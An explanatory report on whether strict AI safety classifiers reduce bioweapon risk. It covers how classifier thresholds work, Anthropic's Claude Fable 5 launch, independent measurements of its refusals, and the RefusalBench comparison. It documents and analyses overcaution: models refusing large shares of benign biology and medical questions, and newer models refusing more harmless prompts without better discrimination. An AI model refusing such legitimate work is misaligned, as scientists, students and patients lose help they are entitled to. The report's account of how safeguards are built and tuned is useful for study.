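# Do strict dual-use classifier thresholds reduce the risk of biological weapons?

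## What a classifier threshold decides, and why its value is disputed

A safety classifier is an automated filter that AI developers run alongside a large language model, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. The classifier is usually a smaller AI system. It scores the danger of a user's request, or of the model's answer as it appears, and blocks the exchange if the score is above a set threshold. Developers use classifiers to block requests that could help someone make a biological weapon. This is difficult because much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can be used for legitimate science and for making weapons. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity, points out that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine.

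A developer can set a classifier to block only plainly dangerous requests, or set it more strictly so that it also blocks borderline requests, which are useful to ordinary science and possibly useful to an attacker. In 2026, Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model with a strict setting that blocked almost all biology queries. It is hard to establish whether such strictness makes an attack less likely, because several steps lie between a blocked request and a prevented attack.

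### From score to block

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind Anthropic's filters. The method starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what content is permitted or restricted. For instance, the rules permit high-school chemistry but not content about buying restricted chemicals. A language model writes example requests and answers for each category, and the researchers train two classifiers on them. The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier reads the answer as it is written and, at each new token (a word or piece of a word), estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the system stops the answer.

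*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version, tested on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, that reads the answer together with the question and works in two stages. A check on the model's internal activity, which uses very little compute, scores all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a second classifier that uses more. For that 5.5%, a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the exchange continues. The system therefore has two thresholds, and only the second can block an answer. The first only sends doubtful exchanges to the second classifier, a step that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares to calling in a manager.

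When a classifier blocks a request, the user gets either a refusal or a fallback, which is an answer from a less capable model than the one they chose. Both happened at Fable 5's launch, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that blocked biology requests to Fable 5 have gone to Claude Opus 5 since August 2026. With a fallback, scientists and attackers alike lose only the difference between the two models' answers.

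A classifier's score doesn't determine where the threshold should be, so whoever sets it has to trade off two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier blocks, and a false negative is a dangerous one that it lets through. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier stricter, which reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the largest share of harmful test cases within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on multi-turn chats from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the classifiers in their experiments to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Both groups first chose a refusal rate they could tolerate, and that choice determined the share of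 dangerous requests caught.

### Two ways of being strict

A developer can also block more requests by widening the definition of danger and leaving the threshold alone. Lowering the threshold under a fixed definition blocks requests that the classifier rates as less likely to be dangerous, while widening the definition adds whole subjects that even a perfectly accurate classifier would then block every time. A user whose question goes unanswered may not be able to tell which change was responsible.

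The BioTIER benchmark, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, illustrates the second kind of strictness. It sorts 542 expert-written prompts into three tiers, and SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) applies it to models from ten developers. The first tier covers a narrow set of highest-risk topics that SecureBio would restrict. The second covers potentially risky research that it would open to verified researchers, and the third covers benign and close-to-boundary biology that it would leave open to everyone. Moving the definition from the first tier to the second deliberately blocks a great deal of professional research. Lowering the threshold would block some of that research by mistake, even if the definition stayed at the first tier.

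In its biology safeguards for Fable 5, Anthropic counts dual-use professional research among the content the classifier should stop. As a precaution, it also has the classifier block a safety margin of surrounding content that is very probably harmless.

This distinction affects how to read published error rates. When Anthropic wrote about Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards in September 2026, it defined false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. By that definition, blocking a virologist's harmless request under a rule covering virology is not a false positive, though it is one in the ordinary sense of a harmless request that gets blocked. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally blocked fewer legitimate chemistry questions at the same level of protection, so better engineering can reduce the errors that come from uncertainty. But blocks that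 the rules require end only when the developer narrows the definition or exempts the user.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a classifier's threshold or its definition has changed. Between early October and early November 2026, SecureBio saw one Anthropic model's score for answering benign prompts rise from about 37% to 57%. Either change could produce such a rise.

### Rare attackers among many scientists

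Small differences in a false-positive rate can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model receives 10 million biology requests, of which 10 are malicious. A lenient setting catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest, or about 10,000 requests. A strict setting catches 9 and wrongly blocks 5%, or about 500,000.

| Setting (invented figures) | Malicious requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless blocks per catch |
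|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 8 | about 10,000 | about 1,250 |
| Strict | 9 | about 500,000 | about 55,600 |
| Difference | 1 | about 490,000 | about 490,000 |

The strict setting catches 9 of the 10 malicious requests instead of 8, but it also produces about 490,000 more false blocks, because harmless requests outnumber malicious ones by a million to one. If there were 1,000 malicious requests and everything else stayed the same, the strict setting would catch 100 more, with about 4,900 extra false blocks for each. Nobody knows the true number of malicious requests. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes the protections for the company's Claude Opus 4 model, acknowledges that there are no solid real-world statistics on the risk.

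False blocks also make a block less useful as a warning. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) mentions the possibility of investigating users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers. In the example, about one in 1,250 blocked requests is malicious under the lenient setting, and about one in 55,600 under the strict one.

The example counts single requests, but an attacker probably needs more than one. Anthropic assumes in its 2025 safeguards report that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that an attacker needs three answers and the classifier's misses are independent of one another. The lenient setting, which misses 20% of malicious requests, then lets all three through 0.8% of the time, and the strict setting, which misses 10%, does so 0.1% of the time. In that case the strict setting adds little protection. But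 the misses are probably not independent. If one person's requests all resemble ordinary research, a classifier that misses the first will probably miss the others too, and the strict setting's advantage stays close to ten percentage points.

### What a narrow classifier costs

Published refusal rates, all reported by Anthropic about its own systems, suggest that blocking plainly dangerous content need not inconvenience most users much. Sharma and colleagues designed an early prototype to prioritize protection, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version refused about 1.74%. Another, with a constitution confined to chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which Anthropic reports as not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.05% for the January 2026 version,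 measured during a one-month shadow deployment, in which the system scored live traffic without acting on it.

Anthropic presents the move from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because Cunningham and colleagues also report a figure of 0.073% of production traffic for their own implementation of the older design, and the drop from there is about a third. Either way, the burden on users is low, at least on average across everything people ask a chatbot.

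An overall block rate is a poor guide to how often specialists are blocked. Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical-weapons classifier wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It blocked 3.4% of everyday chats about chemistry, in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself declined. The rate depends heavily on which requests are counted. If 1% of requests concerned biology and every block fell on those requests, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of biology requests were blocked.

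Few people object to a narrow classifier at these rates. The dispute is over borderline content, where the questions that could help someone build a biological weapon are largely the same ones people ask for legitimate reasons.

### From a blocked answer to a prevented attack

Suppose that someone sets out to build a biological weapon and turns to a chatbot for help. A stricter setting prevents the attack only if four conditions hold together. The attacker must need borderline content from the model, since plainly dangerous requests meet a block at either setting. The strict setting must block what the lenient one would pass. No substitute may exist, whether a textbook, another model or a knowledgeable colleague. And the rest of the attack, from obtaining materials to releasing the agent, would have to succeed once the answer had come through. Let *b*, *s*, *n* and *r* stand for the probabilities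 of these conditions, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Then:

*P*(strictness prevents the attack) = *b* × *s* × *n* × *r*

No factor can exceed 1, so the product cannot exceed its smallest factor. If a substitute exists in 999 of 1,000 cases, *n* is 0.001 and the stricter setting prevents at most one such attack in a thousand, however accurate the classifier is. A small product leaves the policy question open, because a single successful attack could do enormous harm. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) places the danger among low-probability, high-impact scenarios.

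The factors *r* and *n* also tend to move in opposite directions. A trained team with a laboratory has a fair chance of completing the remaining steps, so *r* is high, but it can find most answers without a chatbot, so *n* is low. For a novice, *r* is low and *n* is high. Strict thresholds help most against people in between, who are capable enough to finish but still need the chatbot's help, and estimates of the benefit depend heavily on how many such people there are.

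Multiplying probabilities can also favour the classifier. Sharma and colleagues treat a weapons project as a series of steps that must all succeed, with a 95% chance at each step given a fully detailed answer, 50% given half the detail and 5% otherwise. Over 50 steps, their classifiers cut the chance of success by about five orders of magnitude. They offer this calculation as an illustration, and it treats the steps as independent, although real novices can recover from mistakes. It also compares a model with classifiers to one without, using results from the prototype that refused 44% of traffic, so it cannot show what a strict setting adds to a lenient one. By setting the lowest chance at 5%, they also assume that people without the model's help have almost no other source of help.

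That assumption concerns marginal uplift. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model than without it, and marginal uplift is the part that the person could not have got from other available sources. Its size depends on which sources one counts. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report measures harm against a world in which attackers have only the kinds of tools available in 2023. By that measure, a block can count as protection even if another current model would answer the same question. The relevant comparison for the factor *n* is with what an attacker can use today.

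### The arguments over strictness

Sceptics of strict thresholds often argue that making a pathogen takes tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down, and that a chatbot's text may not supply it. If most would-be attackers fail in the wet lab, where people physically handle living material, then *r* and the value of withholding an answer are both close to zero. Anthropic addresses this objection and reports a small trial from 2024, in which some participants carried out basic laboratory protocols with Claude and others with only the internet. The trial found no evidence of uplift, but every participant did surprisingly well, which Anthropic reads as a hint that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than many suppose. The trial had only eight participants and used simple protocols, so it supports very little. The participants' success also complicates the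 case for classifiers, because novices who manage well with the internet alone have less need of the model.

Open-weight models are the second reason for doubt. Anyone can download and run them outside their developers' control, and a classifier on Anthropic's servers doesn't affect their answers. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a post on a researcher's personal site, describes a small test in which the researcher and a colleague asked two Claude models and four leading open-weight models a question about a method in clinical diagnostics. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. All the others answered, and the colleague, an expert in the subject, scored the best open-weight answers at 85% and Claude Opus 5's at 75%. With one benign question and one grader, the test cannot establish what open-weight models would contribute to a weapon, but it does show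 that when a strict setting blocks an ordinary research question, a good substitute can cost a few cents.

A third argument is that the necessary information is already in the published literature. In 2026 Anthropic described several cases of biological misuse on its platform, and Wain-Hobson, in *Anthropic Park 2*, quotes the virologist Marc Eloit, formerly of the Institut Pasteur, as saying that he had seen none that required AI. A 2023 experiment, which Anthropic cites, found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with a language model and plans written with the internet alone. But Eloit adds that AI puts such protocols within reach of a wider audience, which weakens the sceptical reading of his remark. Even if every necessary fact is published, the literature may be of little use to someone who cannot find the right paper or recognise a wrong one.

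Defenders of strict settings build on that gap between information and help. They argue that closed frontier models, the most capable systems, available only through their developers' services, give an uplift that neither the literature nor weaker models can match. A user cannot ask a website a follow-up question when a procedure goes wrong. In controlled trials that Anthropic ran in 2025, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with an unguarded Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors than those with basic internet access. The trials tested only written plans, and the control group had no rival model. Anthropic also says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". If that self-reported finding is right, *n* is high for this model and the sceptics'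 second and third arguments become much weaker. The finding would not show how much of the uplift lies in borderline content, which is the only content that a strict setting blocks and a lenient one does not.

Some scientists object that strict thresholds burden people who work on treatments and vaccines, and do so unpredictably. bede.im recounts a week in which Claude Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA yet freely discussed the genomics of dangerous viruses. Others object to who makes the decision. Wain-Hobson reproduces comments to the journal *Science* from a professor who worries that a company can judge a line of research dangerous and shut it down. Wain-Hobson is unsympathetic, and replies that academics have a poor record of policing risky virology themselves. Strict thresholds can also weaken security. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic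 AI, Pt. 2* warns that treating ordinary biomedical inquiry as suspect would push work into less accountable channels. A researcher who moves to a downloaded model is no longer subject to the account monitoring that a developer's own service provides.

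## Claude Fable 5: a launch with almost all biology blocked

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and was available only to a small group of vetted partners. Fable 5 was open to anyone and came with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Anthropic said in its launch post that Fable 5 would for the time being hand most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model. Within three months, outsiders had measured this setting and Anthropic had loosened it, so there is more evidence about Fable 5's classifiers than about most other strict classifiers.

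### Why Anthropic blocked so much

Anthropic's earlier models already had classifiers for a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. In the launch post, Anthropic said it no longer trusted this to be enough, because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research and because its models had become better at real scientific work. It reported that its newest models beat specialised protein models at a prediction task from gene therapy without being trained for it, and warned that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The case for a strict setting therefore depends on Anthropic's assessment that the model could give attackers significant uplift.

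Neither reason explains why the classifier also had to block school biology. Anthropic says a classifier needs repeated tuning before it can separate dual-use research from harmless questions, and it also has to withstand people who try to get around it. Starting with a very broad classifier let the company release the model for every other subject while it continued this work. Anthropic wrote in August that holding the model back until the classifier was ready would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, had said much the same on launch day. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes her calling the approach "deliberately more conservative" and acknowledging that some legitimate scientific work would go to the weaker model.

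Launching with the broad classifier gave customers roughly 40 more days of access to Fable 5 than waiting for a narrower one would have. Anthropic announced the narrower classifier on August 7, 59 days after launch, but for about 19 of those days nobody outside the company could use the model, because Anthropic took it offline after a US government export-control order of June 12. The extra access helped programmers and lawyers, but biologists gained little from it. In its argument, Anthropic also compares the broad launch only with a delay. It could have launched with the older, narrow classifier alone, an option it had rejected as too risky.

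Anthropic estimated at launch that its safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions across all subjects. Its narrow classifier of January 2026 had refused 0.05% of traffic. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests, but the burden had clearly grown. The 5% figure was of little use to biologists. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

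### What happens to a blocked request

What a user sees after a block depends on the product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models explains that the web, desktop and mobile apps pass a flagged request to the latest Opus model and tell the user which model answered. The API, through which developers send requests from their own software, by default returns a refusal and a category for the reason. Developers can switch on a fallback or write their own. Most independent evaluators used the API, so many recorded refusals where the apps would have returned an answer from Opus.

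Anthropic prefers fallback to refusal because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. This is also why it could use such a broad classifier, since a student whose question about mitochondria was wrongly blocked would still get an answer from Opus 4.8. Plainly dangerous requests still go unanswered, because Anthropic runs its narrow weapons classifiers on all its recent frontier models, including the ones that receive the fallbacks.

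The protection that a fallback gives can change when Anthropic replaces the fallback model. By August, Claude Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 in that role. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 answers biology questions itself because Anthropic considers it less dangerous than Fable 5 in that area. If Opus 5 is better at biology than Opus 4.8, as one would expect of a successor, then the switch made each block less of an obstacle for both scientists and attackers.

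Users also need to know when a fallback has happened. Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, aimed at people using it to build advanced AI systems, which weakened the model's answers without any notice. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the angry response from AI researchers. Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. The biology fallback had a visible notice from the start.

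### The complaints

Goldman quotes Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, as saying the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Penn acknowledged that Anthropic would block some harmless requests at first and said the company was working on improvements.

A second wave of complaints followed when the model came back online at the start of July. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collects posts from X. One user asked about mitochondria and got a basic answer along with a notice about the safeguards. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz asked for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research, and wrote that he would waste no more time on the model. In the notice shown to such users, Anthropic said that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now", that they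 might flag safe and routine work, and that this allowed the company to offer the model's abilities sooner. The posts show that the classifier blocked trivial questions, but not how often, because people share the most absurd cases.

In June, an anonymous biologist argued in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that regulators might come to require Fable 5's launch setting of every model, which the biologist feared would stop people from asking about their own health or their undergraduate coursework. The post also accused Anthropic of making strong claims about biological risk while showing little public evidence of competence in biology. Anthropic had promised at launch to narrow the safeguards, and in August it did so for health and education. That change answers the complaint about everyday questions, but not the fear about regulation, which remains speculation,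 or the charge that the claims of risk lack good evidence.

### What outsiders measured

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) carried out the most detailed independent test in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. Their preprint appeared in July, so it describes the launch setting. They tested Fable 5, two older Claude models (Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5 on 6,845 questions from eight biomedical question sets. They asked each model every question once, through the API, with no worked examples. They scored the answers against fixed answer keys and counted refusals separately from wrong answers.

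Fable 5 refused 1,945 questions, or 28% of the total. More than half of the refusals came from a single set.

| Question set | What it tests | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Diagnosing rare diseases from a list of symptoms | 1,122 | 1,115 | 99.4% |
| PathVQA | Interpreting images of tissue samples | 171 | 71 | 41.5% |
| PubMedQA | Answering questions from a research abstract | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% |
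| MedQA | US medical licensing exam questions | 1,273 | 222 | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist exam questions | 2,450 | 305 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist questions with clinical images | 400 | 32 | 8.0% |
| VQA-RAD and SLAKE | Interpreting radiology images | 429 | 0 | 0% |

The other three models refused at most 0.4% of the questions in MedQA, PubMedQA and the text part of MedXpertQA, and none in RareBench. Question difficulty doesn't explain the gap, because all three models correctly answered 215 of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong. Fable 5 scored 96.6% on the MedQA questions it answered. If refusals count as wrong answers, its score was 79.7%, well below the older models.

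The refused questions had little to do with weapons. In MedQA, questions from the preclinical science part of the exam made up 92.3% of the refusals but only 45.1% of the questions that Fable 5 answered. Similarly, many of the refused image questions in MedXpertQA described a patient but asked about basic mechanisms, such as the structure of antibodies or the electrical activity of the heart. In RareBench, a large share of the refused cases were inherited metabolic disorders in children, such as phenylketonuria, which no one can spread as a weapon.

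Okonkwo and colleagues tested several explanations for the RareBench refusals. Their original prompt told the model that it was assisting a specialist physician, so they repeated the 1,115 refused cases with a neutral prompt. Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them. They conclude that the type of disease best predicts refusal, with rates ranging from 48.8% in one group of cases to 99.7% in another. They attribute these rates to the original prompt, but this can't be right. Under that prompt, Fable 5 refused all but seven cases in the whole set, whereas a rate of 48.8% in a group of 82 cases would mean 42 answers. The rates match the repeat with the neutral prompt, where they add up to exactly 1,011 refusals. So the type of disease seems to affect which of the refused cases get through when the prompt is neutral.

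The preprint contrasts these results with Anthropic's documented purpose of keeping dual-use research away from attackers. It suggests that either the classifier was acting far outside its scope or Anthropic had another safeguard it hadn't described. A simpler explanation is that the classifier's announced coverage was broader than its purpose. The launch post said that most biology and chemistry requests would fall back, which would cover preclinical exam questions unrelated to that purpose. The post had also led the researchers to expect that refused questions would go to Opus 4.8. They were puzzled that none did, but the API's default setting explains this.

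If Anthropic meant to block nearly all biology, it is harder to explain why Fable 5 answered more than 80% of the questions in MedQA and more than 85% of those in the text part of MedXpertQA. The classifier may have reacted more to questions that read like a biology course than to questions that read like a patient's notes. That explanation doesn't fit RareBench, however, and Okonkwo and colleagues say they could not find a single mechanism behind all the refusals.

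*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an informal web page that has not been peer-reviewed, reports a smaller test with similar results. The test put the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, to Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions. Opus 4.8 answered all of them in the same setup.

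| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The page emphasises that the classifier blocked high-school biology more often than virology, which is closer to what it was presumably meant to catch. This finding is weak because each subject had only 15 questions. Even if the true rates were equal, a gap this large would appear in about one test in ten. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the high overall block rate in biology and chemistry. For comparison, Anthropic's 2025 chemical-weapons classifier wrongly blocked 1.5% of MMLU's chemistry questions.

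Neither test included dangerous requests, so neither shows how many of those the launch classifier caught. A filter that blocks questions about giraffes might stop nearly every attacker, or it might miss anyone who phrases a request like a doctor's question.

### The August revision

On August 7, Anthropic announced that it had replaced the launch classifier. Over several weeks, it had rewritten the rules in the classifier's constitution and described harmless uses in detail so that the classifier would allow them. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the retrained version would still "generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research.

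In Anthropic's own testing, the revision reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. The company said users should see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, lab results or coursework, and healthcare professionals would get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still trigger fallbacks. Anthropic acknowledged that this left the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development, and said it planned to give vetted researchers separate access.

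If people asked similar questions before and after the change, the 85% figure means that about 85 of every 100 launch fallbacks involved requests that Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer two months later. The rest are a mix of dangerous requests, dual-use research and harmless questions that the classifier still blocks as a safety margin. Anthropic hasn't said how large each part is.

The new rules narrowed what the classifier should block, and the new training data helped it recognise harmless requests near the boundary. Anthropic did both at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from each.

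The text of Anthropic's announcement gives no false-negative rate from before or after the revision, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the revision weakened the protection. If the launch classifier missed 1 in 100 dangerous requests, the new one might miss 1 in 100 or 10 in 100, and either result would be compatible with 85% fewer fallbacks. Anthropic could settle this by running both versions on the same set of dangerous and dual-use requests and publishing the two miss rates. It must have done some testing of this kind to say that the new classifier still generally triggers, but "generally" could cover a wide range of rates.

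Complaints continued after the revision. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, quotes one observer's joke that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Anthropic had said in its announcement that some false positives would inevitably remain.

### After Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. IntuitionLabs reports that the model can still pass biology requests to Opus 5, and that vetted researchers can get looser safeguards through an invitation-only programme. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that refusals "remain frequent" on tasks close to biology and cybersecurity, but gives no separate rate for biology.

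LatchBio, a company that makes data-analysis software for biologists, tested Fable 5.1 on release day with its own benchmarks. Its results are not peer-reviewed. The main finding across 10,552 runs was that Fable 5.1 refused many tasks. It answered only 7 of the 100 tasks in one benchmark, TxBench-PP, and refused every long, multi-step task. It nearly always refused work on pathogens, as Anthropic's rules would suggest. It also refused some work with a less obvious connection to weapons, such as assessing how a person's genetic variants affect their response to a drug. It never refused tasks on laboratory animals such as zebrafish and mice, and it readily helped with statistical methods.

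These results are compatible with the 85% reduction that Anthropic reported for Fable 5. Anthropic measured fallbacks across its products, where many people ask about their health or homework, while LatchBio tested the kind of professional work that Anthropic had said it would keep blocking. Working biologists were probably not much better off in September than in June.

### What the blocks cost users

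Several groups have measured how many answers are lost to refusals, but only on test questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports Vals AI's results on a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when a fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered the questions it refused. When Vals AI counted those refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. No one has published a comparable figure for real research, such as the number of analyses that scientists abandoned or the time they lost.

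The same results suggest that a fallback lowers scores only slightly on exam questions, which Opus 4.8 usually gets right. The loss may be larger on harder work. Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark of long tasks done with software tools. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where a safeguard switched to Opus 4.8. The comparison is imperfect because the diverted tasks, many of them in science, may have been harder. A better test would give both models the same blocked tasks, with the safeguards removed from Fable 5, but outsiders would need special access to run it.

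Some blocks come after work has begun. Constantin mentions users whose sessions stopped mid-task but doesn't say how many. In LatchBio's data, most refusals outside the biosecurity benchmarks came after Fable 5.1 had started its analysis. In the median case the model had run four commands, and in 40% of cases it had opened a file in a format that biologists use for data on individual cells. LatchBio suspects that the raw data in these files set off the classifier. It recommends switching on a fallback model so that users don't lose their progress, an option Anthropic already offers in the API.

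Strict classifiers also make results harder to reproduce. Anthropic can change a classifier on its servers at any time, so the same request to the same model may get an answer one month and a refusal the next. Refusal rates also vary with the software used to run the model. In one of LatchBio's benchmarks, Fable 5.1 refused 16.8% of the time in Claude Code and 49.3% of the time in another tool, Pi. Okonkwo and colleagues found that, of three cases of the same genetic disorder from the same source, two were answered and one was refused. Anthropic discloses each fallback, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that Claude Code recorded it in a separate log, which testers had to search to find out which model had done the work. IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and any fallback, and to repeat important analyses. It is unknown whether this variation in refusals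 has spoiled any published research.

The evidence that researchers have moved to other providers is the weakest. NDTV Profit reports that some users threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and Unutmaz said publicly that he had given up on Fable 5. Some of these users may have stayed, and others may have left without posting about it. Anthropic could check its records for a fall in use among biologists, but it couldn't tell from them whether those who left had switched to a competitor or to an open-weight model on their own computers.

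## RefusalBench: do stricter systems tell dangerous requests from harmless ones?

The tests of Fable 5 included no dangerous requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on both risky and harmless requests in May 2026, shortly before Fable 5's launch. It found that the models that refuse most are often poor at separating risky work from harmless work. The evidence is strong for successive versions of Claude Opus, but weaker as a ranking of all 19 models, because the ranking depends on which requests are counted as dangerous.

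### Matched prompts

RefusalBench consists of 141 requests for help with computational protein design, which means using software to predict or invent proteins. The requests come in 47 groups of three, and each group repeats the same task with different target proteins. In the benign version, the target is a human protein with no biosecurity flag. In the borderline version, the target comes from an organism that requires the second-highest level of laboratory containment or that the World Health Organization treats as a priority pathogen. In the dual-use version, the target is a toxin, or it comes from an organism that requires the highest level of containment or appears on the US government's list of specially regulated agents. Since only the target changes within a group, a difference in refusals should reflect how dangerous the target appears, not the type of task.

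The researchers sent every prompt to every model five times, for a total of about 13,400 requests. They told each model, in a one-line instruction, that it was a helpful computational biology research assistant. Other AI models then classified each response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer.

A separate control set contains 15 prompts that any careful model should refuse. Each asks for practical help in making something more harmful and mentions no medical or defensive purpose. The researchers have withheld the text of these prompts. All four Claude models tested refused them every time, as did GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once in 75 attempts. Their low refusal rates on the main prompts are therefore not evidence of good judgement, because they answer nearly everything.

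### Youden's J

A refusal rate alone cannot distinguish a discerning system from one that refuses everything. Weidener and colleagues therefore use Youden's J, a measure from medical diagnosis:

*J* = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

J is a model's refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus its refusal rate on benign ones. It is 1 for a system that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 for a system that refuses both at the same rate, which is no better than chance. Claude Opus 4.7, a strict model, refused 100% of the dual-use prompts and 76.6% of the benign ones, so its J is 0.234. Llama 3.3 70B, the most lenient model, refused 0.4% of the dual-use prompts and none of the benign ones, so its J is 0.004. Kimi K2.6 refused more prompts than any other model, but its J is only 0.038 because it refused benign prompts almost as often as dual-use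 ones.

| Model | Benign refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused | All refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.671 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.298 |
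| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.132 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.004 |

Overall refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. One passage in the paper gives the range as 0.6% to 94.9%, but the first pair of figures appears in the abstract and matches the averages of the rates for the three risk classes.

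xAI's Grok 4.20 has the highest J at 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second with 0.677, but the gap of 0.11 could be due to chance. Each risk class has only 47 prompts, and asking the same prompt five times adds little independent evidence. When calculated from the number of prompts instead of attempts, the margin of error is roughly ±0.12 for Grok 4.20 and ±0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

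J also gives both kinds of error equal weight, which few people would. Grok 4.20 refused far fewer benign prompts than Opus 4.6, but it let through 18% of the dual-use prompts, while Opus 4.6 let through none. If the two kinds of request were equally common, Opus 4.6 would be the better choice for anyone who thinks missing a dual-use request is more than about 1.7 times as bad as refusing a benign one. In real use, harmless requests vastly outnumber malicious ones, which raises the 1.7 threshold in proportion.

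### Stricter without better discrimination

The comparison between versions of Claude Opus avoids this problem. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Opus 4.7 refused every prompt that Opus 4.6 had refused, plus 23 more, of which 21 were benign and two borderline. Its J fell by 65%. All three versions refused every dual-use prompt, so Opus 4.7 does worse on this test however one weighs the two errors.

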